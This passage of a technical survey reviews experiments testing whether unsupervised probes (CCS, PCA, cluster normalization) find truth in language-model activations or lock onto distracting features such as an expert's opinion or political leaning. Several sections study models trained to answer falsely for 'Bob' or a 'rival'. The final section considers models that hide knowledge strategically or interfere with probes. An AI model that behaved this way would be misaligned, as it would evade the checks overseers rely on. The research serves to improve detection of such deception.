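On an ordinary dataset, a method can beat prompting, random probes and PCA even if it can't tell truth from other features. If the right answer accounts for more of the variation in the contrast differences than anything else does, any method that finds the most prominent feature will find truth. To test whether a method finds truth specifically, researchers have to repeat the comparisons on questions where another feature is just as prominent.

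Scoring a probe only against the truth isn't enough on such a dataset. Suppose each of 100 film reviews comes with a randomly chosen opinion, which is right for 50 of them. A probe that always follows the opinion gets 50% when scored against the truth, and so does a probe that guesses. Scoring both against the opinion separates them, because the first gets 100% and the second still gets 50%. The 50 reviews on which truth and opinion differ are the most informative. Every answer there matches exactly one of the two, so a probe that matches the truth on 20% of them matches the opinion on the other 80%.

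### Inserted words and opinions

Farquhar and colleagues first tested a meaningless feature by adding "Banana" to the end of half of their film-review prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the other half. On Chinchilla, the unsupervised methods classified the original reviews well, but accuracy fell to 50% when the words were added, because PCA and k-means sorted the prompts by their last word. CCS gave mixed results over 50 random starts, but a substantial number of its probes matched the inserted word every time.

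The same inserted words did less harm when the task was to identify the topic of a text. The topic lay along the first principal component and the inserted word along the second, so PCA and k-means stayed accurate. CCS sometimes found the topic and sometimes the inserted word. This is good evidence that the results depend on which feature varies more.

A more realistic distraction is the opinion of a character named Alice. The prompt describes her as an expert whom everyone copies, states her view of the review, which is chosen at random, and then asks the model for its opinion. CCS, PCA and k-means all predicted Alice's opinion accurately and did poorly on the review itself. This time the CCS runs mostly agreed with one another, so a probe that comes out the same from every random start may still have found the wrong feature. The effect was weaker in a version of T5 trained to follow instructions,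 and became clear only when the prompt repeated Alice's view several times.

The supervised probe worked well in all these experiments, which suggests that the right answer could still be read from the model's activations. However, Farquhar and colleagues report the probe's accuracy on the questions it was trained on, and a probe with thousands of weights can partly memorise those. Later experiments on other models used held-out questions and give more reliable ceilings.

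The review is in the prompt, so a reader can judge its sentiment without Alice's opinion. Following her therefore seems to be a mistake, even though an expert's opinion is normally evidence and a model has no way to know that the researchers chose this one at random. The probes also may not track her beliefs at all. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a probe could get the same result by checking whether the last word of the prompt matches the word in Alice's opinion. The difference matters for future methods because extra consistency checks could probably rule out word matching, but might not rule out the beliefs of a simulated person, which can be as consistent as the truth.

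### An opinion the prompt never states

In another experiment, Alice never gives her view of the question being asked. Instead, the prompt contains worked examples in which she identifies the topics of texts. She answers correctly unless the topic is a company, when she always gives the wrong answer because she dislikes capitalism. Half of the test texts are about companies. Farquhar and colleagues used the other half to set each probe's sign, so a probe that follows Alice should score close to 0% on the company texts.

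Almost half of the CCS probes did track her opinion about companies, while remaining fairly accurate on other topics. PCA and k-means stayed accurate on both companies and other topics. So PCA isn't always more likely than CCS to pick up a feature other than truth, even though it selects for variance alone.

The wording of this prompt makes the result harder to interpret. Each half of a contrast pair ends with "Alice says" and one of the two choices. If Alice always gets companies wrong, the half with the wrong topic accurately reports what she would say. A probe that matches Alice's answers may therefore be tracking whether the final sentence is true rather than the topic of the text.

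In *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), Laurito, Maiya and colleagues tried to reproduce the result, but none of their CCS probes followed Alice on companies. PCA was 100% accurate on companies, even though the zero-shot accuracy of the same model, Mistral 7B, fell from 96% to 39% when the examples showed Alice's bias. An unsupervised probe therefore stayed accurate while the model's output changed, although the model may simply have been giving Alice's answer, as the prompt invites it to. Laurito and colleagues think model size is the most likely reason for the different CCS results, since Chinchilla is ten times larger and may represent Alice's bias more clearly.

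### Changing only the instructions

Even when a prompt includes no character's opinion, its wording can determine what a probe finds. Farquhar and colleagues tested Chinchilla on TruthfulQA with a plain prompt, with instructions to read each question literally and avoid common myths, and with the same instructions addressed to a "Professor Smith". The instructions improved the unsupervised methods, especially PCA and k-means. If these methods detected the model's knowledge, the instructions shouldn't make much difference.

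Laurito and colleagues repeated this comparison with Mistral 7B on CommonClaim, a set of true and false claims, and included a supervised probe and zero-shot prompting.

| Method | Plain prompt | Literal instructions | Professor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 72 | 71 | 65 |
| CCS | 66 | 73 | 76 |
| PCA | 66 | 79 | 79 |
| Supervised probe | 81 | 81 | 81 |

The supervised probe gets 81% with every prompt, so the information is equally readable in all three cases. PCA comes within 2 points of this ceiling with the instructions but is 15 points below it without them. It beats zero-shot prompting with two of the prompts and does worse with the third, so a researcher who had tried only one prompt could have reached either conclusion about which method is better.

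Ordinary datasets can contain competing features too. Schouten and Bloem tested CCS on SNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. When they read activations at the answer word, accuracy averaged 71%, with a standard deviation of 14 points between random starts. They conclude that CCS is unreliable on datasets whose contrast pairs fail to isolate a single feature. Large differences between random starts are therefore a warning sign, and a user can detect them without labels by checking how often the probes disagree. But agreement between probes doesn't guarantee that they track truth, as the experiment with Alice's stated opinion showed.

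### Removing a distracting feature by clustering

Laurito and colleagues propose a remedy that changes only the mean subtraction. Their method, cluster normalization, works as follows:

1. Average the two activations in each contrast pair.
2. Group the questions by these averages, using an algorithm that chooses the number of groups itself.
3. Within each group, subtract the average "Yes" activation from the "Yes" versions and the average "No" activation from the "No" versions, and rescale both.
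4. Train CCS or run PCA on the result.

Grouping by the averages is meant to keep truth from affecting the groups. Each pair contains one true and one false version, so the effect of truth should cancel out when the two are averaged. The effect of "Banana" doesn't cancel, because the word appears in both versions.

Suppose the truth coordinate of a contrast difference is +2 or −2, while a second coordinate is +3 for every "Banana" question and −3 for every "Shed" question. Subtracting the mean of the whole dataset leaves the second coordinate with a variance of 9 and truth with a variance of 4, so PCA finds the inserted word. Subtracting each group's mean separately turns the second coordinate into zero, because it is constant within each group. Truth still varies within each group, so PCA now finds it.

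The results for Mistral 7B on film reviews are averages over 50 runs.

| Inserted feature | Method | Usual mean subtraction | Cluster normalization | Supervised ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 53 | 77 | 94 |
| Random words | PCA | 51 | 81 | 94 |
| Alice's opinion | CCS | 56 | 77 | 85 |
| Alice's opinion | PCA | 68 | 69 | 85 |

Measured from chance, cluster normalization raises the share of the gap that CCS recovers from 7% to 61% with the random words, and from 17% to 77% with Alice's opinion. PCA improves a lot with the random words but hardly at all with Alice's opinion. Only a few of the CCS probes in the Alice experiment had followed her opinion, and most were near chance on the reviews. The score against the distracting feature is useful because a probe that misses the truth has not necessarily found the feature that the researchers inserted.

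Zero-shot prompting on Mistral 7B got 86% on the film reviews without random words, more than either probe got after cluster normalization. Adding Alice's opinion to a different prompt lowered zero-shot accuracy from 68% to 59%, which is below the accuracy of the improved CCS probe. Phi-3, a smaller model, still got 92% from zero-shot prompting with Alice's opinion in the prompt, so her opinion doesn't always make the output inaccurate.

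Cluster normalization didn't help in the CommonClaim experiments that changed the instructions. Each experiment used the same instructions for every question, so there were no differences in instructions for the clusters to separate. The method also needs the right answer to vary within each cluster. If "Yes" were right for every question in a cluster, subtracting the cluster's averages would remove the information about truth too.

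Canavan and colleagues later tried cluster normalization on GSM8K after adding a professor's answer to each prompt, but found no appreciable improvement for CCS or PCA. This is possibly because the professor names a different number for every problem, while Alice's view is always one of two words, which makes her reviews easy to group. Nobody has tested this explanation, but a method that can only remove features that form distinct clusters would miss many of the distractions in real text.

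### When the model answers falsely

A model's own false answers can also be a competing feature. Mallen and colleagues studied this with their 96 models, one for each combination of 8 base models and 12 datasets. The models answer truthfully for "Alice" and falsely for "Bob". Bob's answers follow simple rules that are sometimes right. For example, when asked whether a city is in the northern hemisphere, he answers "yes" if it lies east of Greenwich.

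The main test is to train a probe on the easiest quarter of the questions in Alice's prompts and evaluate it on the hardest quarter of those in Bob's. This setup imitates a situation where people can check only the easy answers. The table gives the PGR, with a probe trained on Bob's answers as the floor.

| Method | Trained on Alice's easy questions | Trained on all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised probe on contrast pairs | 0.75 | – |
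| CCS | 0.54 | 0.15 |
| PCA | 0.54 | 0.36 |

Two differences between the training sets may explain the surprising fall in the last column. The larger set includes hard questions, on which the model may represent the answer less clearly, and it includes Bob's prompts. In Alice's prompts, the truth and the model's answer are nearly always the same, so a probe that finds either will look accurate. The two can differ in Bob's prompts, so the answer the model is about to give becomes a second feature that is consistent across all the prompts, and CCS does not favor truth over it.

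Another experiment by Mallen and colleagues suggests that Bob's prompts are the main cause. When they trained the probes on Alice's questions of every difficulty and tested them on Bob's, CCS and PCA both recovered 0.66 of the gap, so hard training questions alone evidently don't make these methods fail. The comparison isn't exact, because the test also included Bob's easier questions.

The results on individual datasets only partly fit this explanation. A probe that followed the model's answers would have a PGR of about zero. After training on all questions, CCS had a PGR of −0.04 on judging whether one sentence implies another. Its AUROC there was 0.64, which is well above chance and almost exactly that of a probe trained on Bob's answers, so CCS may have been following the model's answers. On subtraction, its AUROC was about 0.42, so it leaned towards Bob's false answers. But on squaring,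 CCS did as well when trained on all questions as when trained on Alice's easy ones, and nobody has explained why.

The prompt can also affect the results. When every prompt for Mistral 7B ended by asking whether the statement was factually correct, PCA recovered 0.67 of the gap after training on all questions and 0.64 after training on Alice's easy questions. With the original prompts, the figures were 0.35 and 0.59. Asking explicitly about factual correctness may make truth vary more than the model's intended answer does, in which case variance would no longer lead PCA to the wrong feature.

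### Labels that cannot separate truth from the output

Supervised probes can fail in a similar way. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) built a game in which the prompt gives the model a secret value of 0 or 1. Training rewarded the model for reporting the value to an "ally" and the opposite value to a "rival". Probes trained only on ally prompts, with the correct values as labels, had an average AUROC of 0.006 on rival prompts at the final layer of Gemma-2-9B. Probes trained on both kinds of prompt scored 1.000 on the same activations.

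The probe could have scored near zero even if the model had kept the secret value. On ally prompts, the correct value and the value the model is supposed to report are identical, so a probe trained on those prompts could learn either one. On rival prompts the two are opposites, so a probe that has learned the reported value ranks nearly every pair in the wrong order. Probes on earlier layers transferred correctly from ally to rival prompts, which fits Mallen and colleagues' finding that middle layers tend to generalize better than later ones.

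This qualifies the encouraging 0.75 for supervised probes in the "Bob" experiments. We can't tell from a probe's accuracy on questions where the model is truthful whether it will carry over to questions the model answers falsely. Jayabahu fixed the problem with labels from rival prompts, but nobody would have those labels if the model answered falsely only on questions that people can't check. The probes trained on both kinds of prompt also had about twice as many examples, which could explain some of the gain. The game is also easier than most uses of a truth probe, because the secret value is written in the prompt and the probe may just be reading a stored copy of it.

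### Political leaning instead of factual correctness

Canavan and colleagues ran the broadest version of these tests. They compared CCS, PCA and bootstrapping with all their prompting and random-probe baselines and with both ceilings (golden few-shot prompting and a supervised probe). They also included the "easy-to-hard" probe trained on labelled number comparisons.

In the GSM8K test, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model receives a right and a wrong solution to a maths problem and has to choose the more correct one. The researchers then gave one of the two solutions, chosen at random, an irrelevant advantage.

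| Added feature | Effect on accuracy for most methods |
|---|---|
| A professor's answer agrees with one solution | A drop of more than 10 points |
| One solution has extra or unusual punctuation | Within 5 points of the original |
| One solution is in the past or future tense | Within 2 points of the original |

The professor's answer probably does the most damage because it is the most prominent of the three to the model. Canavan and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis and didn't measure prominence separately. Comparing how much of the variance in the contrast differences each feature explains would be one way to measure it.

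Adding the professor also makes prompting less accurate, so the floor can fall along with the method's score. Suppose the floor, the method's score and the ceiling are 65%, 75% and 85% without the professor, and all three drop by 15 points with him. PGR is 50% in both cases, even though the method's accuracy falls from 75% to 60%. A stress test therefore needs to report the raw accuracies with and without the added feature.

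The other two datasets didn't need an artificial feature. One of them, LIAR, contains statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Canavan and colleagues used two uncorrelated labels for each statement, factual correctness and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, all the methods mostly gave the political answer, as they should. When it asked whether the statement was factually correct, every method except the combinations of PCA directions still agreed more with the political labels than with the factual ones.

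An 8-billion-parameter model may not know whether many of these statements are true, since that can depend on an obscure statistic, while their wording often reveals their politics. But ignorance alone would lead to scattered errors. The methods instead produced a sensible classification by the wrong criterion, which a user without labels could easily mistake for success.

On Civil Comments, a collection of comments from news sites, the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit. Every unsupervised or easy-to-hard method except bootstrapping produced labels that matched toxicity at least about as well as they matched sexual explicitness. So describing the task clearly doesn't ensure that a method will find the intended feature.

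Safety-related data can have the same problem. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues report that unsupervised methods did poorly at detecting malicious computer commands even when half of the training examples were malicious. They attribute this to prominent features such as answer length. Class imbalance often made the results worse, but it wasn't the original cause.

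### Questions without a factual answer

A confident score would be reassuring if the methods were less confident on questions that have no right answer. To find out, Canavan and colleagues mixed GSM8K solutions with political opinions and tested the 70-billion-parameter Llama model. An ideal method gives right solutions high scores, wrong solutions low scores, and opinions something in between. Their measure of relative confidence is

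½ Var(G) / [½ Var(G) + ½ Var(P) + ¼ (mean of G − mean of P)²]

where G is the set of scores on maths solutions and P is the set of scores on political opinions. The denominator is the variance of an equal mixture of the two.

| Maths scores | Political scores | Relative confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Half +2, half −2 | All 0 | 100% |
| Half +2, half −2 | Half +2, half −2 | 50% |
| Half +4, half +2 | Half −2, half −4 | 5% |

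Every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method scored below 60%, even though some had an AUROC of more than 0.8 on the maths questions. If the two sets of scores have the same average, a score of 60% means the political scores are spread about 82% as widely as the maths scores. A user therefore couldn't rely on a method's confidence to pick out the questions with factual answers.

The methods failed in different ways. CCS partly sorted the statements by whether they were about maths or politics, as in the last row of the table. Bootstrapping treated the opinions like factual claims and marked all the politically liberal ones as correct. Those labels are coherent and easy to predict from one another, so internal coherence maximization might well have accepted them too.

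CCS's training objective encourages this overconfidence because it applies the same loss to every question. A probability of 0.5 for both halves of a contrast pair is a reasonable response to a question with no right answer, but it gives a loss of 0.25 under the original objective, while a probability near 1 for one half and near 0 for the other gives a loss near zero. The supervised ceiling did much better, partly because its training labels marked which statements were opinions. Mixing maths with politics is also an unusually crude test, as Canavan and colleagues acknowledge, and a dataset of questions on one subject would prevent a method from just separating the two sources.

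### Combining probes and adding easy labels

If truth isn't the largest feature, it may be one of the next few, so an ensemble of several principal components or random probes might still capture it. Each direction's sign can be set without labels by choosing the one that agrees with the ensemble so far. But if most of the early directions follow political leaning, later ones will get the sign that agrees with political leaning too.

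The alternative is to weight each direction by how well it does on an easy labelled task. Canavan and colleagues use weights proportional to

exp[(AUROC on the easy task − 0.5) / 0.1]

A direction with an AUROC of 0.9 on the number comparisons therefore gets about 55 times the weight of one at 0.5. This weighting uses the labels to choose among directions that already vary in the difficult dataset, instead of training a new direction on the easy one.

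A third approach is to train a single probe on a weighted sum of the CCS loss on the unlabelled questions and a supervised loss on the easy, labelled ones. The labels should steer the probe away from features that don't help with comparing numbers, such as political leaning, while the CCS loss keeps it relevant to the difficult task.

No ensemble or mixture did well on all the tests. Ensembles of principal components were the only methods that didn't track the political feature on LIAR, but they did track toxicity on Civil Comments. A user without labels would also have no good way to choose between random probes and principal components, or between the two kinds of weighting.

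Rescaling the probes so that each contributed equally to the ensemble lowered accuracy on GSM8K with the professor's answers. Rescaling prevents the directions with the most variance from dominating, but it also gives more weight to low-variance directions, many of which probably contain little besides noise.

### Limits of the tests

Many of the distracting features in these experiments are artificial. Real datasets don't have "Banana" or "Shed" added at random to the end of their examples, and the professor's answers in GSM8K were no more likely to be right than wrong. In real text, a competing feature is often correlated with truth. If an expert is right 90% of the time, a probe that copies the expert would score 90%, and researchers could detect the problem only on the questions the expert got wrong. LIAR and Civil Comments are more natural, but the researchers still knew about the competing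 features and had labels for them.

There could also be many more competing features than anyone has tested. Farquhar and colleagues argue that it is useful for a model trained on internet text to represent the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people. Each set of beliefs can be as consistent under negation as the truth, so consistency can't distinguish them. They suggest looking instead for structural differences in how a model represents truth, though such differences may not exist.

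Another limit is that Canavan and colleagues used Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Larger models may represent truth more prominently, but they may also represent other people's opinions more clearly. Laurito and colleagues use the second possibility to explain why they failed to reproduce the anti-capitalist result. The experiments don't show which effect is stronger.

None of these tests involved a model that hides its knowledge strategically. The models that answer falsely for "Bob" or a "rival" were trained to do so, and the prompt always contains the word that triggers the false answers. Mallen and colleagues describe a harder case, in which a model always uses a process that doesn't track truth but gives right answers wherever people can check them. Training a probe on those answers wouldn't reveal the problem, because the process would give the true answer to every labelled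 question. A model could also try to interfere with the probe, a possibility Canavan and colleagues exclude from their tests.

The comparisons could next be repeated on models that withhold information because of their ordinary training, rather than because researchers planted the behaviour. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) trains truthfulness probes on Chinese language models of this kind. However, its probes are supervised, and it chooses their settings by searching over ten instructions and every layer. Running CCS, PCA and random probes on the same models would show whether the unsupervised methods can find the information these models censor.
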